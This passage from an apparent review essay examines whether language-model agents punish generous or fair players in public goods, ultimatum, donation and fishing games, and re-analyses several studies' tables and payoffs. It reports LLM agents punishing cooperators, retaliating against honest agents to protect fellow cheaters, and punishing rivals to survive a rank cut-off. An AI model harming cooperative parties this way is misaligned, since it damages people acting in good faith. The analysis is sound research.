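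In the table, a turn is one agent's play in one round, so a single run has 105 turns. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call an agent a high contributor if it gives 15 tokens or more and a free rider if it gives 5 or fewer.

| Players | Runs | Average contribution | Turns in sanctioning group | High-contributor turns | Free-rider turns | Punish-to-reward ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 13.7 | 98% | 53% | 0% | 0.00 |
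| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 14.3 | 98% | 77% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 18.7 | 99.6% | 92% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 14.9 | 59% | 83% | 0% | 0.50 |
| o1-preview | 1 | 9.2 | 48% | 44% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini-low | 5 | 9.3 | 43% | 0% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 5 | 5.4 | 28% | 24% | 69% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini-medium | 5 | 11.1 | 100% | 11% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini-high | 1 | 12.6 | 70% | 66% | 30% | 0.88 |
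| People (2006 study) | 7 groups | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 86% (final rounds) | not reported | 1.66 |

The paper's main finding is that the reasoning models contributed less than the others. Their ratios are more mixed. The highest ratio, 0.88, comes from a single run of o3-mini-high, which was too expensive to run again. The 0.08 for o1-preview also comes from a single run. The seven agents in a run react to each other for 15 rounds, so they are closer to one observation than to seven, and neither ratio is a good guide to what the next run would give.

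Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that language models enforce norms in a fundamentally different way from people. The ratios fit that conclusion, but they also depend on how many low contributors there are to punish. The human groups began with plenty of them, while in five of the nine rows for agents, no agent ever gave 5 tokens or fewer. A Llama agent has little occasion to punish when the others give nearly everything, even if it would punish a free rider. Because the Llama agents almost never left the sanctioning group, the study also can't show whether their rewards kept contributions high or whether they would have given as much without any sanctions.

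### Why the ratio cannot identify the targets

Suppose four agents contribute 20, 20, 20 and 5 tokens, then hand out ten reward tokens and five punishment tokens. The ratio of punishment to reward tokens is 0.5 whether all five punishment tokens go to the agent that gave 5, which enforces cooperation, or to an agent that gave 20, which undermines it.

The ratio doesn't show how much agents punished either, since one punishment and two rewards give the same 0.5 as a hundred punishments and two hundred rewards. Only a ratio near zero is informative about who was punished. GPT-4o's 0.00 means its agents punished almost nobody, including high contributors, relative to how much they rewarded.

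The software records every round's sanctions, so anyone with the logs could calculate a targeting slope like Teo's. The paper sorts the agents' stated reasons for sanctioning into categories, but the categories don't record who the target was.

### What the payoffs imply

The amount of punishment can be estimated, because rewards cancel out across a group and punishment doesn't. By the rules of the game,

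average payoff = 40 + 0.6 × average contribution − 4 × average punishment tokens dealt

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report the average payoff and the average contribution, so only the last term is unknown. The final column below is calculated from these two averages and is not reported in their paper.

| Agents | Payoff if nobody punished | Reported payoff | Implied punishment tokens per turn |
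|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.2 | 48.1 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini-low | 45.6 | 43.7 | 0.5 |
| o1-preview | 45.5 | 43.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.6 | 45.7 | 0.7 |
| o1-mini | 43.2 | 39.8 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.2 | 46.8 | 1.1 |
| o3-mini-medium | 46.6 | 41.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.9 | 41.4 | 1.9 |
| o3-mini-high | 47.5 | 37.0 | 2.6 |

The result for GPT-4o is almost exactly zero, as expected from its ratio of 0.00. In the two single runs, 216 tokens are missing for o1-preview and 1,112 for o3-mini-high. Both numbers are multiples of four, as they should be if punishment caused the whole loss.

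The estimates are least reliable for models that gave many rewards. If an agent sent a reward to a number that didn't belong to anyone else in the group, the token may have vanished, and the calculation would count the loss as punishment. For Llama, 1.1 punishment tokens at a ratio of 0.06 would mean that each agent spent about 19 of its 20 tokens on the others every round. That's possible, but lost rewards could account for some of the estimated punishment. The estimates are more reliable for models with ratios of 0.5 and above, because at least two thirds of the estimated punishment would remain even if all their rewards had vanished, provided that the ratio counts tokens and not separate acts.

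Some of these agents punished a lot. The o3-mini-high agents earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if everyone had contributed nothing and neither rewarded nor punished anyone.

GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini-medium had no free riders by the paper's cut-off, so all the punishment in those runs fell on agents that had given more than 5 tokens. Among the GPT-4o-mini agents, some of it probably fell on high contributors, since 83 percent of contributions were 15 tokens or more. For high contributors to have escaped entirely, the agents that gave between 6 and 14 would have had to receive about 11 punishment tokens each time, losing over 30 tokens. Three or four fellow members could impose that loss together, but only by punishing very harshly and very precisely.

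The o3-mini-high run is even more suggestive. Its agents spent 31 of their 105 turns outside the sanctioning group, and 31 turns were free-rider turns. If these were the same turns, the sanctioning group contained no free riders. Its members would have contributed 15 or more in 69 of their 74 turns and received about 278 punishment tokens. If the high contributors had received none of these tokens, the other five turns would have averaged more than 50 each. The match could be a coincidence, and a few free riders inside the group could have received much of the punishment. But o1-preview shows nearly the same pattern, with 54 free-rider turns and 55 turns outside the group, and one of its agents describes contributing nothing as the usual behaviour there.

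Even if this reading is right, the o3-mini-high agents may not have disliked generosity. If the agents outside gave nothing, those inside gave about 17.8 tokens on average. An agent that gave 15 would count as a high contributor by the paper's cut-off but would have given less than most of its group. Members who gave 20 might have punished it for giving too little, which is not antisocial punishment by Herrmann and colleagues' definition. Telling this apart from punishment of the top contributors requires the logs.

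In one printed transcript, an o1-mini agent joined the sanctioning group in round 1, contributed 10 tokens and finished the round with about −10.7. It could have spent at most 20 tokens on sanctions, so the others must have assigned it at least 8 punishment tokens. In the next round, it described the others' contributions as around 10, which suggests that they punished an agent that had given about as much as they had. The agent then moved to the group without sanctions, contributed nothing, and in later rounds cited the punishment as a reason to stay away. In the human experiment and all seven replications, by contrast, people who received more punishment tended to raise their contributions more in the next round, at least if they stayed in the sanctioning group.

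### Prompts that name the proper target

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried to keep suggestions about goals and norms out of the main prompt. They describe the sanctioning group as one whose members can impose sanctions or rewards on each other, and at the sanctioning stage they ask the model how many punishment or reward tokens to give each agent. The word "punishment" suggests wrongdoing, but the printed prompt doesn't identify anyone as deserving it. However, the paper replaces the detailed sanctioning rules with an ellipsis, so the full prompt may contain a hint that the printed one doesn't.

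To check that the wording didn't drive their results, the researchers also wrote a narrative version in which "community members" invest in a shared project. In this version they do name the targets, telling agents that members can assign punishment tokens "to those who don't invest sufficiently" and reward tokens to those who invest significantly. They also call the sanctioning group "accountable" and the other one "independent". An agent that punishes only low contributors after reading this may just be following instructions.

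Agents see the explanation when they choose a group. The narrative prompt for the sanctioning decision doesn't include it, and agents are told to base the decision on the others' investments and past behaviour. But in the main game, the record that agents receive includes the reasons they gave in the previous five rounds. If the narrative version does the same, an agent that joined "to punish those who invest too little" would read that again when it decides whom to punish. Rereading its own reasons could also make an agent's sanctions more consistent than if it decided afresh each time.

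Llama contributed about the same under both prompts. The o1-mini agents free rode in 46 percent of turns under the narrative prompt, compared with 69 percent under the other, and joined the sanctioning group about as often under both. Each narrative result comes from one run. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that behaviour depends little on phrasing, but they compared only contributions, group choice and free riding, and not sanctions, where naming the target would be most likely to matter.

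Another of their checks has the same gap. They changed the rules for Llama and o1-mini so that a punishment took the same number of tokens from the punisher as from the target, 1 each in one version and 3 each in the other. Falk and colleagues used the same kind of equal loss to test people for spite. A fall in punishment would have been informative, but the results for the models again leave out how much they punished.

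### What reshuffled identities prevent

The software gives every agent a new number in each round. This makes revenge on a particular player difficult, because an agent that lost tokens to "Agent 3" cannot use that number to find the same agent in the next round. The human experiment did the same by listing players in a new random order each round.

Blind revenge remains possible, because a punished agent can punish the highest contributor in the next round. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) cite evidence from Cinyabuguma and colleagues that most antisocial punishment among people is blind revenge.

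These agents know more about who punished them than the participants in the sixteen-city experiment did. Their prompts state how much punishment they received in each of the last five rounds, which Teo's punishment prompt did not. The sample record in the appendix also lists every agent's contribution in a past round and the number of punishments it assigned. A punished agent could therefore check whether high or low contributors had assigned the punishments. It could not see who had punished whom, but if only one agent had assigned any punishments, it could infer that this agent had punished it.

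An agent's contributions can also reveal its identity. If one member always gives 20 tokens while the rest give about 10, the others can recognise it even when its number changes. In the Llama groups, nearly every agent gave nearly all its tokens, so contributions didn't distinguish them. Reshuffling the numbers therefore hides an agent least well when it is much more generous than the rest, and the treatment of such agents matters most here.

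### Agents that should maximise their own score

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, agents can give up 1 point to take 3 from another agent, but they can't reward. The prompt makes their own score their "sole objective". Each group mixes four models from 2024: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. In the other experiments, the players are identical copies, so they differ only by chance.

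However, the prompt for the punishment stage suggests a purpose for punishment. Agents must decide whether punishing is worthwhile "to enforce cooperation", which points towards low contributors. In three of the four main conditions, agents first played simpler games, and after each game another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote them a short strategic lesson. Claude's instructions included, as an example of a good lesson, that punishment should target only the lowest contributor. Some agents may therefore have received a stronger hint, although none of the lessons printed in the paper repeats this advice.

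The paper doesn't report how often agents punished or whom, but the payoffs again imply a minimum amount of punishment. Players who contribute nothing and punish nobody earn 200 tokens over ten rounds. After the full sequence of preliminary games, agents averaged 153.6, so punishment must have destroyed at least 46 tokens per player, which takes about 12 punishment tokens each. Agents that skipped the preliminary games averaged 211.7. When the experimenters replaced Claude's lessons with bland advice, the average rose to 251.1, so the content of the lessons seems to have lowered earnings. Several of the lessons recommended defecting from the first round.

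The few printed transcripts about punishment mostly concern low contributors. A DeepSeek agent punished a player who had given 10 tokens when the others had given between 12 and 15, and called it a worthwhile investment. A Qwen agent considered punishing a player who had given 10 when the average was 13, but decided it would cost too much. A Mixtral agent did not punish because doing so might start a cycle of retaliation. Another Qwen agent wrote in the last round that the others had punished it heavily although it had contributed about as much as the average, and it then contributed nothing. This is the only printed sign that anyone other than a low contributor was punished, and it rests on the agent's own account.

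When agents could each send one word before contributing, average contributions rose from 48 to 71 percent of the endowment, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. The paper's explanation is that agents who signalled an intention to cooperate attracted exploitation and punishment. If so, this would be close to what Herrmann and colleagues found in people, but the paper has no data on which agents were targeted.

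The fall in payoffs may not be real, because the games may have lasted different numbers of rounds. In a version with a multiplier of 4, agents that could communicate contributed everything and earned 480 tokens, which the paper describes as optimal. Ten rounds of full contribution would pay 800 tokens, and 480 is exactly what six rounds would pay. The games without communication must have lasted longer than six rounds, because agents there contributed 55 percent and earned 457.9 tokens, and six rounds at that rate would have paid only 318.

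If the communicating agents played only six rounds in the standard version too, they earned 21.3 tokens per round, compared with 18.4 for the silent agents. The implied punishment would then be about 1.8 tokens per player per round in both conditions. Agents that announced their cooperation would have contributed more without being punished more.

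## One-shot tests: do models punish people who shared fairly?

In a repeated game, an agent that punishes a generous player may be reacting to punishment it received in an earlier round. A one-shot game rules that out because the players meet only once. The experimenter can also decide what the other player did, instead of waiting for a generous player to turn up. Researchers have given language models three such games.

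In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum to a responder. Both keep their shares if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Refusing counts as punishment because the responder gives up their own share to deprive the proposer of the rest. In second-party punishment, two players can help each other, and each can then pay to reduce the other's earnings. In third-party punishment, an observer sees how one player treats another and can pay to take money from the first player, although the observer has lost nothing.

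Most studies use these games to test whether players punish selfishness, but how often they do so is, on its own, weak evidence about antisocial punishment. A model that punishes 98 percent of selfish partners may be enforcing a norm, or it may punish everyone. Measuring how often it punishes fair or generous partners would help distinguish the two.

Herrmann and colleagues' definition also applies to the second-party game, where a partner who returns a gift has given as much as the punisher. In the third-party game, the observer who punishes contributes nothing, so there is no contribution to compare with the punished player's. The closest equivalent is punishing someone who gave the other player at least an equal share.

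### Partners who never cooperated

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models from five families, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. They posed each game to each model 100 times.

In the second-party game, both players start with 100 points and can give 50 to the other, which the experimenter doubles. In the prompt, the model has already given its 50 points and its partner has given nothing. In the third-party game, participant B has gained 30 points by taking points from participant C, who lost 50. In both games, the model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the selfish player. In the ultimatum game, the model states the lowest offer out of 100 that it would accept.

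| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% | 10 → 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% | 9 → 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% | 10 → 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 92% → 74% | 97% → 100% | 20 → 22 |
| Qwen3-30B → with extended thinking | 96% → 57% | 100% → 59% | 28 → 21 |

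The reasoning models punished less in the second-party game in all five families, and the average fell from 78 to 58 percent. In the third-party game, punishment fell in three families and rose slightly in the other two. Li and Shirado claim in their abstract that reasoning consistently reduces norm enforcement. This is too strong, and they acknowledge in their results that the effect on punishment varies.

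The models in the second- and third-party games could not punish a cooperator, because the partner had always withheld the gift and B had always taken the points. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and Shirado wrote that the reasoning model "does not make explicitly offensive decisions toward others", but it had no opportunity to do so in these games. The conference version omits this sentence.

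The ultimatum game comes a little closer to testing this, since a model that demanded more than 50 points would be rejecting an equal split. The average minimums range from 7 to 28 points, so a typical answer accepts an equal split. Some individual answers could still be above 50, which anyone could check in the data Li and Shirado have released. A model also can't use a single minimum to refuse an offer for being too generous, because a model that accepts 30 points automatically accepts 90.

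Without a cooperative partner for comparison, even the high punishment rates are hard to interpret. Punishing was always "Option A", and so was cooperating in two of the other games, a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 396 of its 400 answers across these four games. It may be cooperative and willing to punish, or it may just favour the first option. GPT-4o can't have been choosing Option A every time, because it cooperated in 95 percent of its prisoner's dilemmas but punished only 13 percent of selfish partners. Li and Shirado recommend that future work randomise the order of the options. Running the second-party prompt with a partner who gave the 50 points would also help. A model that still chose Option A would either be punishing cooperators or ignoring what the partner had done.

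Although the games are called one-shot, their prompts also describe future interaction as uncertain, so a model might punish to influence a later round. In the second-party game, both players choose their penalties at the same time. A model might expect its partner to punish it, but it can't be avenging earlier punishment, because there has been none. Li and Shirado also ran a repeated public goods game, in which o1 often gave nothing, but that game had no punishment stage.

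### Equal splits judged by an observer

*Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did include fair behaviour. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed and doesn't appear to have been published in a journal.

In the third-party game, an allocator divides 30 points with a recipient, who has to accept. An observer holds 10 points and can pay a set price, between 0 and 9 points, to reduce the allocator's earnings to zero. The six possible splits range from 15:15 to 20:10 in the allocator's favour. Each observer faces every combination of split and price over 60 rounds, with a new allocator and recipient in each.

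The observers were 1,017 people and 4,068 simulated agents, 1,017 each for GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent's prompt described one of the human participants, including age, gender and scores on psychological questionnaires, and told the model to forget that it was an AI. The large number of agents makes the averages precise, but those averages describe only four models, all released in 2024 or the first half of 2025.

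The table shows how often each group punished, averaged over the ten prices. The rates are calculated from Wu and colleagues' regression coefficients.

| Observers | Equal split (15:15) | Slightly unequal (16:14) | Most unequal (20:10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 15% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 83% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 0.6% | 65% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 90% | 95% |

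Two of the four models almost never punished an allocator who shared equally. They did better than people, who punished 20 percent of equal splits when punishing was free and about 7 percent at the highest price. After an equal split, the allocator has 15 points and the observer has 10, and punishment puts the observer ahead at every price. A player who cared only about beating the allocator would therefore punish every equal split, but DeepSeek-V3 never punished one.

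DeepSeek-R1 punished equal splits about as often as people did, possibly because of the personas. When Wu and colleagues removed the personas, R1 punished in 83 percent of all rounds. Five of the six splits were unequal, so an agent that punished every unequal split and no equal one would also punish in 83 percent of rounds. Other combinations could produce the same average, so confirming that the personas were responsible would require R1's punishment rate for equal splits without them.

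GPT-3.5 punished more than half of the allocators who had shared equally. This may not be antisocial punishment, because the model also punished more often as the price of punishing rose, which suggests that it hadn't understood the game. It may also have copied the sample answer in the prompt. The prompt asked for numbers describing the agent's emotion, and in the sample answer the emotion was unpleasant (−33, with an intensity of 23) and the agent chose to punish. After equal splits, GPT-3.5 reported −35 and 21 on average. The other three models reported pleasant emotions after equal splits, as people did.

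The other models' punishment jumped as soon as the split became slightly unequal. DeepSeek-V3 went from 0 to 92 percent when the allocator kept one extra point, while people went from 10 to 15 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models have learned a rule to punish unfairness and apply it with little regard for how unfair the split is. But much of that rule was in the prompt, where giving exactly 15 "may indicate a fair distribution" and other allocations were "not absolutely fair". Wu and colleagues say these instructions match what people saw on screen, so people may have read something similar and applied it less strictly.

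No allocator in the experiment gave away more than half, but the prompt's phrase "not absolutely fair" also covers generous splits, such as keeping 10 points and giving 20. An agent that punishes only selfish allocators and one that punishes every departure from 15:15 would behave identically on all six splits that Wu and colleagues used. Adding a few splits such as 10:20 would distinguish the two.

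### Reported emotion and punishment

In every round, the agents rated how pleasant and intense their emotion was, once after seeing the split and again after choosing. When the split was unequal, agents that reported more unpleasant emotions punished more. After controlling for the price, the correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3 and −0.10 for GPT-3.5, compared with −0.19 for people.

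To test whether emotion affected the choice, Wu and colleagues ran the game again without asking for emotion ratings. Both models and people punished more when they had to report their emotions. This effect was about as large for o3-mini as for people, and larger for the other three models. They consider this the first causal evidence that language models use emotion to guide moral decisions.

The experiment shows that the emotion prompt as a whole, including its request for ratings, increased punishment. It's less clear that emotion was responsible, because the prompt's sample answer went from an unpleasant feeling to punishment and then to a pleasant feeling, which is the same pattern the study reports. The sample answer in the prompt without ratings was also punishment, but it included no feelings, so the two prompts differed in their examples as well as in what they asked for.

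In a control condition, Wu and colleagues had human participants solve sums and click the answers on the same kind of grid. These participants punished less than those who reported emotions, so the clicking alone didn't cause the increase. The paper reports no such result for the models. A model also writes its first emotion rating immediately before its choice, in the same line of text, so it may simply choose whatever fits that rating. Even if the ratings do affect the choice, they may not reveal a motive.

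For the punishment of fair allocators, the correlations are not much help in any case, since they come only from unequal splits.

### From an equal split to a high contributor

A model that never punished an equal split, such as DeepSeek-V3, could still punish high contributors in a repeated public goods game.

An allocator who shares equally has done what most people expect. If no allocator gives more than that, the test can't detect hostility to unusual generosity. The observer in a third-party game also has no contribution of its own to compare with the allocator's. In a public goods game, the punisher has just decided how much to give, and a player who gave more can make that amount look small.

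The prompts also differ. Wu and colleagues told their agents which split was fair, called the choice punishment, and asked for one yes-or-no decision about one person. Teo's prompt required more of the model. A model that copied numbers or misread the points in Teo's task could harm high contributors, even if it would not punish an equal split in the simpler game.

A model that doesn't punish fair strangers in a one-shot test might still retaliate in a repeated game once it has lost tokens. Very low punishment rates also add up over repeated rounds. In a group of four, each player has three possible targets, so a ten-round game has 120 opportunities to punish. If everyone contributed equally and each player punished at o3-mini's rate of 0.6 percent, there would be about an even chance of at least one antisocial act during the game, and that act could provoke others.

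o3-mini handled equal splits almost perfectly in the one-shot tests. That record would not have led anyone to expect how heavily its agents seem to have punished each other in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' repeated game at the highest reasoning setting, although nobody knows how much of that punishment fell on high contributors.

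## Language-model populations with selection, assigned roles or written rules

In most of the games described so far, agents gained nothing lasting by punishing a generous player, and nobody told them whom to punish. Other researchers have changed one of these conditions in populations of language-model agents. Some remove the poorest agents, so an agent can stay in the game by making a rival poorer. Others assign each agent a strategy that includes whom to punish, or give the whole group a written rule. Any of these changes can direct punishment towards or away from high contributors, regardless of how the model would behave without them.

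### When only the richer half survives

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran populations of twelve agents, all copies of one model, for ten generations. In each round of their donation game, the agents meet in random pairs. One agent, the donor, decides how many units of a resource to give up, and the recipient gains twice that number. Each agent starts with 10 units and alternates between donor and recipient for twelve rounds. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can't expect the recipient to give anything back. But the donor sees what share the recipient gave away in the previous round, what the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

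After the last round, the richer half of the population survives. Six new agents replace the others, and each writes its own strategy after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. The agents are instructed to finish with as many units as possible and are told that the best-performing half will continue.

In a second version of the game, donors can also punish. A donor that spends *x* units on punishment removes 2*x* from the recipient, so it gains one unit relative to the recipient for each unit spent. For each unit donated, the donor loses three units relative to the recipient, because its own total falls by one and the recipient's rises by two.

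Suppose that near the end of a game, the agents in sixth, seventh and eighth place hold 108, 100 and 88 units, and the seventh is about to drop out. If the seventh is now paired as donor with the sixth and spends 9 units on punishing it, the seventh falls to 91 and the sixth to 90, so the seventh survives in the sixth's place. This works only because the eighth agent is far enough behind. With 95 units, it would have overtaken both of them.

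An agent concerned with its rank has most reason to punish whichever agent is just above the cut-off, whether that agent is generous or stingy. If donors give more to generous recipients, generous agents get rich and become the main rivals, but if donors give to everyone alike, stingy agents do. Vallinder and Hughes found that selection favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run without punishment, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. A punisher concerned with its rank would therefore have had more reason to target generous agents among the Claude copies. Such punishment would look like spite in a person, but the agent need not care about being ahead for its own sake.

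The agents couldn't have worked this out precisely, because a donor sees its own total and the recipient's but not the ranking, and doesn't know how many rounds remain.

### Who was punished in the donation game

The option to punish affected the three models very differently.

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Average final resources, compared with no punishment option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | much lower |
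| GPT-4o | 1.65% | slightly higher |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | higher |

Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude 3.5 Sonnet can use costly punishment to reach higher scores. This is doubtful, because the Claude agents punished too rarely to have disciplined fifty generations of agents. They punished in 0.06 percent of encounters. Six pairs playing twelve rounds, over ten generations and five runs, have 3,600 encounters, or 7,200 counting the second game that each generation played to even out the order of turns. The agents therefore punished somebody between two and four times in the whole experiment.

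The threat of punishment may have caused the improvement, since the prompt also warns agents that others may punish them. Chance could also explain it. Without punishment, three of the five Claude runs became cooperative. Average donations in the first generation were between 50 and 54 percent in those runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the other two. If one or two more runs started with higher donations by chance, that could have produced the whole improvement.

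The Gemini agents punished in one encounter out of seven. Whom they punished matters more than it does for the other agents, but the paper doesn't report it. It can't be inferred from the Gemini agents' lower resources, because every unit spent on punishment destroys three in total, whoever the target is.

The printed strategies contain no sign of hostility to generous agents. Several use the word "punish" to mean giving less. One Gemini agent in the tenth generation plans to punish unfairness "with decreasing donations", and a Claude agent adds a bonus for recipients that gave away more than 70 percent. None mentions spending units to take something from a recipient. However, these strategies seem to come from the game without a punishment option, so they are weak evidence about what the Gemini agents did when they had one. A Gemini run cost about nine cents in 2024, so it would be cheap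 to repeat the experiment on a newer model and record what each target had last donated.

Even a steady rise in punishment over the generations would not prove that selection favoured punishers, because new agents rewrite the advice they receive and a model might make it a little harsher each time. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this problem for generosity. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a comparison without selection to separate the effects of selection and rewriting, but it studies a market game, not punishment.

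### A shared lake and a policy chosen by vote

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) made survival depend on an agent's own payoff instead of its rank. The agents are villagers who fish from one lake. Each chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1, eats a fixed amount every round and dies if its payoff falls below zero. The stock collapses if everyone fishes hard, so villagers cooperate by limiting their fishing rather than by contributing to a pot. Each villager can then name one other to punish. Villagers also see each other's effort and results, revise their strategies, propose policies for the community and vote on them. The winning policy appears in everyone's prompts in the next round.

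Harming a neighbour does not help a villager survive here. The punishment prompt determines the target by having each villager decide whether to punish others "who violate these standards", meaning the villager's personal strategy and the community policy. Who counts as a violator therefore depends on what the villagers have voted for.

The first policies printed for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both set every villager's fishing effort at 1.0, so a villager who fished at 0.5 to spare the lake would have broken either one. By round 50, the DeepSeek-R1 villagers had a strict range of 0.6 to 0.65 with penalties, and 0.5 would still have been a violation. The later GPT-4o policies set only an upper limit, which a restrained villager can't break. A population could therefore punish its most restrained members just by enforcing its policy, even if it had no dislike of restraint.

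Gupta and colleagues also simulated simple rule-based villagers. These cannot punish a villager who kept to the agreed limit, because the program treats a villager as a violator only if its catch exceeds that limit. Language models judge violations in words, without this check.

The paper reports how long the populations lasted and how similar their norms were, but not who was punished, so we can't tell from it whether any of the seven models punished restraint. It also claims that punishment and social learning can produce cooperation across different models. The evidence for punishment comes from the rule-based villagers, whose cooperation declined faster after the experimenters switched punishment off. In the language-model runs, Gupta and colleagues removed social learning and voting instead. Populations with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with an overall average of 21.0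 across the versions they tested. The parameter list also sets the cost of punishing to zero. If the language-model runs used that value, the villagers gave up nothing to punish others, so this wasn't costly punishment.

A more recent experiment does relate how agents were treated to how much they contributed, although the sanction was a bad rating rather than a fine. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), twelve agents played a public goods game in groups of four. After each round, agents rated their groupmates from −1 to 1. The ratings influenced who played with whom later, and a very poorly rated agent could lose its place altogether. Agents that contributed less than their groupmates received worse ratings.

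One of the four models was Qwen 2.5 at 7B, and at that size Teo found that high contributors received more punishment points. The two results don't directly contradict, because the reported relation appears to pool all four models and a single model could differ. But the contrast fits the suspicion that small models misread the points in Teo's game, since a rating from −1 to 1 is hard to mistake for anything but praise or blame.

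### Moralists that punish cooperators

Some experimenters decide the targets of punishment in advance by giving each agent a role. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) uses four roles from a mathematical model by Boyd and Richerson, written into the prompts of eight Llama-3-70B agents. The agents eat out in two groups of four and split the bill. Ordering the budget meal counts as cooperating, and ordering the premium meal, which the others help pay for, counts as defecting.

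- A cooperator-punisher always cooperates and punishes defectors.
- A reluctant cooperator defects until somebody punishes it, then cooperates from then on. It never punishes.
- An easy-going cooperator always cooperates and never punishes.
- A moralist always cooperates. It punishes defectors, agents that don't punish defectors, and agents that don't punish those non-punishers.

The moralist's last two duties are to punish agents for failing to punish others, which is called second-order punishment. The moralist may therefore punish agents that have cooperated fully, as in an example from Warnakulasuriya and colleagues. When a reluctant cooperator defects, the easy-going cooperator does nothing, so the moralist should punish the easy-going cooperator. The moralist should also punish the cooperator-punisher, because it punishes the defector but not the easy-going cooperator.

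The table shows one such dinner for a group with one agent in each role, assuming that punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the punished agent's by 3. It leaves out the meals.

| Agent | Order | Punishes | Punished by | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moralist | budget | the other three | nobody | 3 |
| Cooperator-punisher | budget | reluctant cooperator | moralist | 4 |
| Easy-going cooperator | budget | nobody | moralist | 3 |
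| Reluctant cooperator | premium | nobody | moralist, cooperator-punisher | 6 |

Two of the four punishments went to agents that had ordered the budget meal. Both are antisocial by Herrmann and colleagues' definition, because the targets had cooperated as much as the moralist. But the defector received more punishment than any cooperator, so a targeting slope would show that the group punished low contributors more. An experimenter who only counted antisocial acts would report that half of the punishment was antisocial, even though the moralist did not punish anyone for cooperating.

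The experiment consisted of six simulations, one for each combination of starting population and punishment cost, with ten dinners in each.

| Starting population | Model chooses the costs | Damage 3, cost 1 | Damage 6, cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 2 reluctant, 1 easy-going | reluctant cooperators take over | moralists and cooperator-punishers coexist | moralists take over |
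| 2 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 3 reluctant, 1 easy-going | reluctant cooperators take over | moralists take over | moralists and cooperator-punishers coexist |

Moralists did well, but the language model had little to do with that. After each dinner, a formula compares an agent A with a randomly chosen agent B and gives the probability that A adopts B's role:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(B's payoff − A's payoff))

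An agent that is 3 units behind because of a single punishment has a 95 percent chance of switching, and at 6 units behind it is almost certain to switch. The easy-going cooperator seems to have disappeared in all four simulations with stated costs. Second-order punishment could explain this, but each simulation began with only one such agent, which could easily have switched by chance.

The targets also don't show what the model was inclined to do. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues report that agents chose the meal their role required every time and that their "punishment accuracy" was high. Accuracy here means punishing the targets named by the role, so a model could score 100 percent whether or not it would punish anyone unprompted. Muralidharan and colleagues argue more generally that when designers write the parts of a norm into their agents, the experiment shows that the agents follow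 norms but can't show much about how norms arise.

Llama's only choice was the size of the punishment, which it set in two of the six simulations, and defectors won in both. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suggest that the model chose punishments too mild to deter them. If so, Llama itself leaned towards leniency, but two runs are very little evidence.

*Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) argues that punishment can sustain harmful behaviour as well as cooperation. Moralists punish anyone who breaks the prevailing rule and anyone who tolerates a rule-breaker, whether the rule is useful or harmful. If villagers like those of Gupta and colleagues had moralists and a policy of fishing at full effort, the moralists would punish anyone who fished less or who did not punish a neighbour for fishing less.

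### Traits instead of targets

An experimenter can also assign agents a temperament and let them choose whom to punish. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) gave seven GPT-4 agents scores out of seven for vengefulness and boldness. Each agent either takes a test honestly for about 50 points or cheats for about 30 more, and all the agents learn who cheated. In the discussion that follows, a speaker can give up 20 points to take 90 from another agent.

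Groups with high vengefulness and high boldness punished the most. Horiguchi and colleagues ran ten games with such groups and diagrammed who punished whom in each. In two games, an agent that hadn't cheated punished a cheater, and another cheater then punished the honest agent. In their written reasoning, the cheaters who retaliated said they were protecting others who used the same strategy, to raise their own scores. In two other games, almost every agent cheated, and the others punished agents who punished cheating because they judged that those agents were disrupting order.

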